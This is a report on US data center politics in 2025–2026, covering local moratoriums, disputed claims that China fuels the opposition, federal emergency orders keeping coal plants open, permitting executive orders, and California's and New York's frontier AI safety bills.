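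Mayo argues that every month of delay pushes investment "toward China, Europe, and the Middle East", but he does not estimate how much would move. A company that cannot build in New York will probably try another state first, and a data center in Europe would not give China the lead. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) argues more convincingly that almost everyone wants America to win the race but many want the data centers built in someone else's town. States can behave the same way. New York and Texas paused within three weeks of each other, and a long pause in Texas could have slowed the national buildout.

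In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of Brookings favor holding companies accountable over stopping construction. In New York the two approaches overlap, because Hochul ordered the pause to give agencies time to write standards. Pausing first keeps developers from getting approval before the new rules are in place, as Stratos did in Box Elder County. It also delays sound projects until the agencies finish, and New York's agencies have no binding deadline for the study that would end the pause.

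## The claim that China is behind the opposition to data centers

In the spring of 2026, as more towns and states turned against data centers, some supporters of the buildout began to claim that China was behind the opposition. This version of the race argument is aimed at the opponents and does not address their objections.

A council that counts emails for and against a project needs to know whether residents wrote them, and the public has a fair interest in who pays for political campaigns. But the claim that China is behind the opposition to data centers can mean very different things. Chinese accounts may have posted against data centers without attracting attention, and foreign money may have reached a national group without starting any of the local fights. The evidence for these weaker claims is much better than the evidence that China created the opposition.

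### The reports behind the claim

Three advocacy groups supplied most of the material that politicians later cited. One of them, Power the Future, campaigns for American energy production. Its *Manufactured Outrage* (April 2026) is mostly about American donors and environmental organizations, which the group accuses of stirring up opposition to help elect Democrats. China appears mainly as the country that gains when a project fails.

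Also in April, the American Energy Institute reported that 12 organizations opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. The donors were in European countries such as Switzerland, Britain and Denmark, according to Columbia Gorge News.

The third report, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), was the most concerned with China. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, published it in May. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been an adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Domino Theory noted. Lyman described three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits funded by an American living in Shanghai, and European billionaires.

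According to Lyman, this campaign culminated in a panel that Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on April 29. Two of the four speakers were Chinese scholars with ties to their government, and one of them called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative". But Sanders had introduced his moratorium bill five weeks earlier, so the panel cannot have prompted it.

### Chinese accounts and their audience

The best evidence that people in China tried to influence the debate is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The first group's users wrote their requests in simplified Chinese and hid their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

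The campaign's operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's auctions for future power supply. The message was that data centers were pushing up prices and ordinary households were paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the strips beside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers. The complaint about prices did not originate in China. Pennsylvania's governor made much the same one in his August order.

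OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning no sign that the posts reached a real audience. The second group of accounts, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, did no better. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

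OpenAI wants more data centers and had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese campaign against them, so its finding about the campaign's reach is more credible. But OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, and a more careful operation could have used Chinese ones.

In August X also reported that it had identified 200,000 accounts as part of suspected Chinese influence operations, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about data centers and energy in ways that X thought could manipulate the debate. Axios didn't say how many people saw the posts. Its headline is far stronger than this evidence, and the article itself describes the organic opposition as "very real".

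The accounts with larger known audiences have no proven connection to China. Industry groups gave reporters a sample of foreign posts, including some from "Indiana Life", a Facebook page based in Bangladesh that has 44,000 followers and regularly warns that data centers will harm the state. The groups blamed China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence, but Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that they could not say how many of the posts came from those sources. The people running a page like this may simply want advertising money from angry readers.

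Chinese state media also criticize American data centers openly. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites an October 2025 video by the broadcaster CGTN and a March 2026 article in *China Daily*, both about rising electricity prices. Lyman finds it revealing that China subsidizes its own data centers at the same time. That is hypocritical, but China's government could welcome the opposition to American data centers without having started it.

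Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology relations, told Semafor that Chinese state media exploit disputes already underway in the United States and were probably "riding that wave" (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Darren Linvill, who co-leads a Clemson University center that tracks foreign influence campaigns, said, "We haven't found much." In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, he added that Chinese bots were not posting much about data centers and that state media were more interested in promoting China's own. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry.

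Edward Owen, a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the threat more seriously. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (2026), he argues that Beijing knows it can catch up if American construction slows, and that its propagandists have long targeted state and local politics. He concedes that propaganda will not derail the buildout but thinks it could make it more costly. Sacks and Owen both think Chinese outlets are using the issue, and disagree mostly about the propaganda's effect. Owen is probably right that there will be more attempts, but he gives no example of one that made a project more expensive.

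### Foreign money

Foreign money has reached national groups that oppose data centers, and most of the documented money is European. Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, has given about $7.5 million to the Indivisible Project, $4.4 million to Americans for Financial Reform, $2.1 million to the Sierra Club and $50,000 to Greenpeace USA, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. All four groups signed a December 2025 letter to Congress calling for a national moratorium on data centers.

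These groups work on many issues, and the totals do not show what Wyss wanted the money to achieve. Lyman considers the clearest example to be a $1,255,000 grant that Wyss's foundation made in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that organized the letter, called for a moratorium in October 2025 and describes itself as the first national organization to do so. The grant therefore came before the national campaign it supposedly paid for.

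The money with the closest connection to China comes from Neville Roy Singham, the American in Shanghai. Lyman cites an estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. He also cites a New York Times investigation that found groups in Singham's network closely followed Chinese government positions and supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against data centers that named two of Meta's sites. A donor sympathetic to Beijing therefore helped fund a group that now campaigns against data centers, but this does not show that the Chinese government provided the money or that Singham gave it to oppose data centers. Much of what Lyman quotes from the rest of the network concerns export controls on chips.

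Some of these claims became stronger as politicians repeated them. Lyman reported that Delhi police, in a case against an Indian news site, had accused the Chinese government of being the network's "ultimate paymaster". Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, presented this accusation as something that "various investigations have found" in a letter released by his office, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026). Wayne Christian, a Texas oil and gas regulator, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering* (2026) that, according to Power the Future, Chinese state-linked outlets "may have helped fund" the activism. He added "if proven", but the group's report traces the money mostly to American donors.

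Power the Future makes a better point about secrecy. Food & Water Watch does not name its individual donors, and its two largest institutional gifts in 2023, totaling $8.25 million, came from community foundations in Ohio and California that let people give anonymously. Some of these anonymous donors could be foreign, but secrecy is not evidence that they are. The secrecy is a reason to require more disclosure from every group in the debate, including those that support the buildout.

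### Whether any of it started a local campaign

Power the Future shows convincingly that national organizations help local opponents. Sierra Club chapters in Georgia and Wisconsin published toolkits for residents, and a Food & Water Watch organizer said that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea". Opponents who call the movement entirely local are exaggerating, but it is ordinary politics for American groups to advise American residents.

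Power the Future's claim that residents read from a common script is weaker. Its side-by-side comparison pairs "ratepayers pick up the tab" in Virginia with "costs shifted onto families and businesses" in Wisconsin. People worried about their bills could easily have written these phrases independently. The group also says the residents are real and their concerns about water and power are legitimate.

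Lyman's second report, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, published in June, makes the most specific claim of local effects. It counts 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that Lyman considers part of Singham's network, and associates them with ten moratoriums, one ban and four scrapped projects. But the party may have campaigned in towns that would have refused the projects anyway, so the count does not show that its campaigns decided the outcomes.

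*From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a broader objection from Ben Green, who studies information policy at the University of Michigan. Green said that a government able to change opinion in so many parts of American society would probably use that power for something more important than data centers. This is a good reply to the idea that China created the movement, but it doesn't rule out a small, cheap effort to encourage it, like the one OpenAI found.

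Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Stratos data center in Utah, went further than the three advocacy groups by accusing particular local opponents. In interviews, including one with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business on May 11, he said his staff had studied IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named Alliance for a Better Utah, the nonprofit that later sued over the Stratos approvals, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that works for Democratic candidates. He said China was the only adversary that would want to stop the country from building. Status reported that he gave no evidence beyond the IP address analysis. An IP address can suggest where a comment came from but cannot show who paid for it.

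NPR checked the nonprofit's tax records, and WNYC broadcast the results. The group took in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in other years over the past decade. The group's communications director said O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate said the firm had posted about Stratos but was not leading the opposition.

On June 25 O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that the two groups, or three people he had also named, "are funded by China". Bartiromo told viewers the next day that "Fox News Media apologizes for the error" (Media Matters, *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary*, 2026). O'Leary confirmed to FOX 13 News that he had received a legal demand letter before he issued the correction. He may have written it to avoid a lawsuit rather than because he had changed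 his mind, but he would have had little reason to say he had no evidence if he had any.

### Influencers paid to warn about China

Supporters of the industry have also paid to spread a message. Capelouto cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Lyman and Power the Future treat similar messages and hard-to-trace money as signs that the opposition to data centers is not genuine. By that standard, public fear of losing to China would also be suspect.

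The standard is poor in both cases, because people can sincerely believe something that someone else is paid to say, and the paid version may be accurate. The two campaigns also differ. The accounts that OpenAI banned pretended to belong to Americans, while WIRED described payments to influencers. But an audience would want to know about the sponsor in either case. In Chandler, residents objected partly because Kyrsten Sinema was speaking for a coalition that technology companies funded.

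### What the accusation achieved

The accusation led to several requests for investigations in Washington. On June 4, three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, Bob Latta and John Joyce, wrote to the FBI director and the heads of the president's science council. They said they had "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by June 18, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*.

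The letter relied on the reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. OpenAI had not yet published its findings, so the letter did not draw on the strongest evidence of Chinese activity. Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* that neither report establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. On the day of the letter, a reporter asked President Trump whether he was worried that China was funding the opposition. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said, and added that the two countries "do things" to each other.

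Cotton wrote to the Justice Department six days later, and six House members did the same on July 21. Cotton noted that the department had not charged anyone in Singham's network under the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. In their letter, the House members cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Congressional committees had been looking into his network since at least 2025, though data centers may have added to the interest in him. In August, Axios described the House committee's request but did not report that any briefing had taken place.

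The accusation has had no visible effect on local decisions. No council or county is known to have cited Chinese influence as a reason to approve a data center or drop a moratorium. O'Leary's interview with Bartiromo came a week after Box Elder County had approved Stratos, and demands to shrink the project still followed. John Fetterman said China was fueling an "overreaction" after Pennsylvania's governor had signed his order. In surveys by the University of Pennsylvania, opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 12 percentage points between late winter and early August.

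One reason may be that many of the accusers accept that the complaints are reasonable. Cotton wrote that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. McEwen, a former Republican congressman who wants hearings on foreign influence, says residents' questions about electricity, water and land deserve serious answers. Officials who agree with them still have to answer those questions, whether or not Chinese accounts have posted about the subject.

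The accusation gave opponents another grievance. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called it "lazy and insulting" to communities with real concerns. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) used O'Leary's retracted claims to attack the race argument as a whole, although one developer's false accusation is weak evidence about how close China is in AI.

Alliance for a Better Utah at first treated the matter as a joke and made a fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle. It filed the defamation suit against O'Leary and Fox News on July 15, along with Joshua Kanter, Finlayson and her firm. The plaintiffs say the accusations cost them money, damaged their reputations and led to continuing threats to their safety, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

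## Federal emergency orders and faster permits for power and data centers

Local officials could keep refusing permits despite the accusation that China was behind the opposition, but the federal government has powers that don't require local consent. In 2025 and 2026, the Energy Department declared emergencies to stop old power plants from closing, and President Trump told federal agencies to shorten or skip their reviews of data centers.

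### The Campbell coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, without the consent of its owner or the state. Outside wartime, the secretary must first determine that there is a "sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" or a shortage of electricity, generating equipment, or transmission equipment. If an order may conflict with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

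The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, can generate 1,420 MW. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. The company bought a 1,200 MW gas plant as part of the replacement. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) recounts that the state's utility regulator and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 states, approved the plan. They had found that the replacements would be cheaper and cleaner and would more than make up for the lost generation.

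On May 23, 2025, eight days before the Campbell plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available for 90 days. He has since renewed the order six times. The latest renewal runs until February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026). That is more than 20 months after the planned closing date.

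### AI in the orders and in the speeches

In the second order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), Wright repeated his reasons for the first, none of which concerned AI. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, had warned that MISO's region might run short of reserves in the summer. Michigan had already lost coal and nuclear plants, and closing Campbell would add to the losses. MISO's latest auction for future power supply had shown that supply was tightest in summer, although it also "demonstrated sufficient capacity".

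Data centers appeared in the second order, in August 2025, as a "new and unexpected source of load growth". Wright noted that more than twenty AI companies operated in Michigan, citing a website's list of the state's top 21. This is weak evidence of electricity demand there, because a software company can rent computers in another state. He also cited more relevant evidence that Consumers Energy planned to supply 1 GW to a large data center and was discussing data center projects within a 9 GW pipeline. Wright repeated the passage in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-9* (2025) that November.

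The case for a shortage became stronger in 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-16* (2026), Wright cited a new NERC assessment that put MISO's region at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, because data centers were raising demand while older plants closed. He also cited the grid emergency MISO declared during a winter storm in January. But he acknowledged that NERC had rated the region's risk that winter as normal.

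This growth in demand matters legally because a sudden increase in demand is one of the grounds for an order under section 202(c). The race argument adds a reason why the country must meet that demand quickly, but Wright did not make it in the orders. The sixth, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), runs to 12 pages and mentions neither China nor a race. The closest he came was to quote two statements by Trump. In one, Trump accused unnamed "hostile state and non-state foreign actors" of targeting American energy infrastructure. In the other, an April 2026 memorandum, he called coal power essential to national defense and listed AI among the technologies that need a steady supply. Wright did not estimate how much AI development would slow if Campbell closed.

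Officials were less restrained in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Trump promised to use emergency powers to help companies quickly build power plants for AI, and spoke of competing with China. When the Energy Department published a report on grid reliability that July, Wright said the AI race would require much more round-the-clock power. But he did not always use this argument for Campbell. His statement on the seventh order was about blackouts, affordable electricity and the unreliability of wind and solar power. The Justice Department defended the orders by citing "a surge in demand from data centers and the specter of power cuts", according to Raw Story's *Trump sued after ordering coal plant to stay open*, summarizing a New York Times article.

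AI competition was therefore a public reason for emergency action on energy in general, while the legal reason for keeping Campbell open was a shortage of power. AI competition probably wasn't the deciding reason either, since Wright issued the first order without relying on data centers and the administration had a separate policy of supporting coal. The Michigan Attorney General (2025), Dana Nessel, devoted part of her challenge to what she called a White House strategy to prop up the coal industry. Consistent with that claim, the department has celebrated coal plants "saved from premature retirement" in its press releases. However, Trump had already named AI data centers as a cause of rising demand in an April 2025 order on the grid, before the first Campbell order, so Wright may have had them in mind from the start.

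The orders also do less for data centers than the speeches imply. Wright specified each time that Campbell "shall not be considered a capacity resource", so utilities cannot count it toward the supply they must secure in advance. A developer therefore cannot rely on the plant to power a new site, although it can help MISO through a heat wave.

### The cost and who pays it

Keeping the Campbell coal plant open had cost $80 million by the end of September 2025, or more than $615,000 a day, according to Canary Media's *Trump cites ‘emergency’ to keep Michigan coal plant online into winter*. Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million by November 2026, according to Walton's (2026) *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

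Utilities across MISO's northern and central states share the company's cost and can pass it on to their customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, granted the company's request for this arrangement in August 2025 and added it to MISO's rules (*Order on Complaint*, 2025). Wisconsin is one of those states, and in April 2026 its governor, Tony Evers (2026), wrote to Wright that the orders for "expensive coal power plants" in the Midwest were a misuse of emergency authority.

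Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell open "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives." Campbell ran at 61% of its capacity during a hot June in 2025. Judging by the figures in the sixth order, it averaged only about 28% in the first five months of 2026. A backup plant can be worth having even if it seldom runs. But the fact that Campbell ran during a storm doesn't show that it prevented a blackout, because MISO might have found the power elsewhere at a higher price.

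Campbell was the first of at least seven plants to receive an order. By June 2026 the department had also issued orders for coal plants at Centralia in Washington state, Craig in Colorado, and Culley and Schahfer in Indiana, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Inside Climate News reported an order that month for the Stanton coal plant in Florida. Power Magazine's *Winter Reliability Concerns Spur Fresh DOE Intervention for PJM, MISO* (2025) describes another for two units at Eddystone, in Pennsylvania. The number of plants under an active order changes as orders expire and Wright renews them.

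Canary Media cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that using emergency orders to keep open all the aging plants likely to face closure by 2028, more than 60 GW in total, could cost consumers nearly $6 billion by the end of Trump's term.

### The court's answer

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The department's best argument may be that a foreseeable problem can count as an emergency if the government has to act now to avert it. Judge Robert Wilkins asked Michigan's lawyer about this possibility at the hearing in May 2026, using climate change as an example, according to S&P Global.

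The question matters for any attempt to use section 202(c) for the buildout because most of the shortage the department fears is in the future. A 2025 survey by MISO and its member states projected a possible surplus in the summer of 2026, then a deficit growing from 1.4 GW in 2027 to 8.2 GW in 2030, which gives officials several years' warning.

On September 11, 2026, Wilkins and two other judges ruled unanimously against the department (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The court held that Wright had exceeded his authority. It wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" invites "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the ..." (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

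The ruling did not close the plant. It concerned the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and Wright issued the seventh on November 13. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court has since refused the department's own bid to overturn the decision, as Howland (2026) reported on December 8 in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

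The department can keep Campbell open until a court also sets aside the current order. The process favors the government, because its orders take effect immediately and challengers must ask the department to reconsider before they can sue. Nessel asked it to reconsider the second order in September 2025. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) is dated January 21, 2026, two months after the second order expired. Wright therefore kept the plant running for well over an extra year despite losing the legal argument.

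### Executive Order 14318

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, and to the equipment and power supply that serve them. A project qualifies for special treatment if its developer commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, or if the government selects it for national security or other reasons.

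Many of the order's provisions concern the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions. Trump told agencies to identify types of data center work that they could exempt from detailed study. They must also presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself make a study necessary. In other provisions, he told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its rules on air and water permits, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer land.

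Trump's order revoked Joe Biden's order of January 2025, which had also offered federal sites to AI developers, with conditions about clean power. Trump said his order was meant to extend America's lead in technologies important to security and prosperity. As in Executive Order 14179, he named no rival and did not estimate how much delay federal reviews had caused.

The order helps only projects that need something from the federal government. The data center that Chandler rejected would have used 150 MW and cost $2.5 billion, so it would have met both of the order's thresholds. But it needed a rezoning from the city, which no federal agency could grant.

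### A data center on federal land

Agencies have carried out much of the order. Early in 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers let data center developers who need certain Clean Water Act permits skip the public notice period. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting developers start construction before they have air permits. The Energy and Defense departments began working with companies to build at federal sites. *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*, an article by Hoplamazian that Spotlight PA published in August 2026, describes these steps.

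The clearest case of federal power advancing a project is in Boulder City, Nevada. That summer the Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on public land inside the city's boundaries without asking the city and without an environmental assessment of the project itself. The city was still working out its policy on data centers, and it will have to provide the site with emergency services and some utilities.

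In Boulder City, unlike in Chandler, federal officials did not have to persuade or threaten the council, because the federal government owned the land and could approve the project itself. But the approval caused much the same reaction as the threat in Chandler. One resident called it "tyranny" at a council meeting in July, and another called it "a surprise attack". The council voted unanimously to appeal. Lisa LaPlante, the city's communications manager, said residents had become more outspoken against data centers since the federal government stepped in.

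The dispute has already spread beyond the site. Boulder City officials are preparing rules for data centers, which LaPlante said they had in a way been forced to do. Dina Titus, a Democratic member of Congress from Nevada, asked the governor to halt state tax breaks for data centers on federal land until legislators could review them. If the governor agreed, developers at other sites on federal land would also lose tax breaks because of the approval.

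It is too early to expect many finished data centers on land opened under the order, because agencies first had to choose sites and find developers, and construction alone takes more than a year. Approvals are a better measure for now, and Hoplamazian says the federal effort has opened "a handful" of sites.

### Connecting large loads to the grid

Waiting for a grid connection can delay a fully permitted data center by as much as six or seven years. In October 2025 Wright used a rarely invoked power of the energy secretary to ask FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission grid. Under his proposal, the rules would apply to any new user above 20 MW. Users would pay for the grid upgrades they need, and those who agreed to cut their consumption when power was short could get a faster review.

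The request was sensitive because states have traditionally controlled how electricity customers connect to the grid. It could also do more for developers than Executive Order 14318, since nearly every large data center needs a grid connection and only some need a federal environmental permit.

FERC has acted to speed up connections, but Hoplamazian reports that this will ultimately require regional grid operators to change their own rules. In October 2026 MISO proposed a 120-day study for users larger than 200 MW that are paired with new generation in the same zone, usually the same state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). The 120 days cover only the study, and the developer must then build the power plant and any new lines.

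The Energy Department's own orders suggest that a shorter federal review would often save little time. FERC approved a quicker process for new power plants in MISO's region in July 2025, two days before Trump signed Executive Order 14318. To explain why he needed to keep an old coal plant, Wright wrote in the Campbell orders that this process was unlikely to add any capacity for several years. The plants it covers are at least three years from operation, and some buyers wait up to seven years for a gas turbine.

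Grid operators and states can also slow grid connections. In August 2026, Texas stopped new data centers from advancing toward a connection while it audited them. Most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's usual authority.

### Looking for an acceleration

Several people who follow the industry told Hoplamazian that the federal measures had not made data centers much easier to build. Ben Schifman, who studies technology at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, saw no major change in permitting, "if any change at all". He considered local zoning, state and city permits, grid connections and equipment shortages to be bigger constraints than federal permits. Darrell West of Brookings said the administration had failed to speed things up because local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs.

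The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since late 2024, and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI saw no clear acceleration in construction. This is limited evidence about the order's effect, because even the fastest sites take more than a year to build, so most of those that opened by the summer of 2026 must have started before Trump signed it. Growth has not slowed either, and Cottier pointed out that it might have without the federal measures.

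The more convincing explanation is that most permits are local, which fits the Congressional Research Service's findings on who controls siting. It also means that average federal review times would be a poor measure of the order's effect. Many data centers never needed a federal review, and at Boulder City the government skipped the project's assessment instead of speeding it up. The order probably saved time for a few projects that needed federal land or permits but had little effect on the total.

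Congress could do more, because it can rewrite the environmental laws that agencies must follow. But its negotiations over permitting have been stuck for years. According to Hoplamazian, Trump made a compromise harder by interfering with clean energy projects and weakening environmental protections. Those policies have little to do with AI, but they may have prevented a permitting law that the AI industry wanted.

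Staci Pies of INCOMPAS, a trade group, shares the administration's aim of making data centers easier to build, but said the main hurdle was the time it takes to learn what a community wants and reach a deal with it, which faster federal permits do not address. Faster permits may make a deal harder to reach if residents suspect that the government has skipped the review that would have answered their questions.

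Wright has called concerns about data centers "overblown". He also said that data centers "can be almost anywhere" and that the difficulty was deciding which communities should host them. This weakens the race argument as a reason to overrule a particular town, because the government could look for a town that wants a data center.

### Bills, air quality and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration mainly answers complaints about electricity bills by saying that the country needs more supply. MISO gave this view some support before the Campbell orders, when Jennifer Curran, a senior vice president there, told Congress in March 2025 that coal and gas plants might be closing faster than suitable replacements could open. But MISO had also approved Campbell's closure, so her general warning does not show that the region needed this plant.

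The White House's other answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, in which seven large technology companies promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centers require. More companies have joined since. Unlike the China argument, the pledge addresses one of the most common local objections, that data centers raise household electricity bills. But it is voluntary, so a household whose bill rises anyway cannot use it to get the money back. Residents would have a firmer guarantee if state regulators wrote the same promise into the rates that data centers pay.

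The pledge also does not settle who should pay for plants like Campbell. Wright cites data center demand as one reason for keeping the plant open, but utilities across the region share the cost and can charge it to all their customers. If data centers are partly responsible for the emergency, the companies that signed the pledge are not paying their full share of the cost.

The government has mostly offered developers relief from air quality rules. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal, a company could start building before regulators had decided whether its emissions were acceptable. Regulators may find it harder to refuse a permit once the company has spent heavily on the site. The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights group, brought against Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under the Clean Air Act. The department argues that it can have the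 case dismissed because the suit threatens an "immediate and pressing" need for energy infrastructure. In the Campbell orders, Wright did require the plant to follow environmental rules "to the maximum extent feasible" while responding to the emergency.

Trump has tried to win communities over as well. At an event for new signers of the pledge, his guests included a school superintendent and a teacher from Richland Parish, Louisiana, who credited a Meta data center with $50,000 bonuses for educators. Trump called the towns that want data centers "the smart communities" and advised the others, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it." Local officials still decide on zoning in most of those other towns, so the towns can still fight data centers.

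## California's and New York's frontier safety bills, 2024–2025

Towns and federal agencies decide where data centers and power plants go, but they have little say over the AI models that run there. Legislators in California and New York tried to regulate the models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), although opponents in California had warned about China in both years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to weaken it.

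### What each bill required

All three bills concern catastrophes rather than everyday harms. SB 1047 covered mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses. It also covered cyberattacks, and actions a model took on its own, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In June 2024 that was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

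SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down before they trained it. They would also have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe before releasing it, and the bill would have barred its release if the risk was unreasonable. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers were training models covered by the bill.

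SB 53 mostly regulates what developers disclose. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but California sets no standard for what the frameworks should achieve. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

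| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
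| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines differ more than the table suggests. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, however much the model cost.

### The race argument against SB 1047

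The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

*Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to Wiener from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made a more careful case that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Kwon argued that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China", while SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

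Kwon's argument is mainly about which government should make the rules. If engineers had left San Francisco for Texas, California would have lost tax revenue, but the United States would have lost little to China. Moving would not have exempted a company from the bill either. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill covered any company that offered its services to Californians. Kwon also did not estimate how long the bill would delay a model, although OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to do so.

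Eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their concern for open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what others did with it. Four days later, two of the eight wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly. Near the end of their long letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed", but their main points were that the science of safety testing was too undeveloped to support such a law, and that Californians could still download open models published by developers elsewhere.

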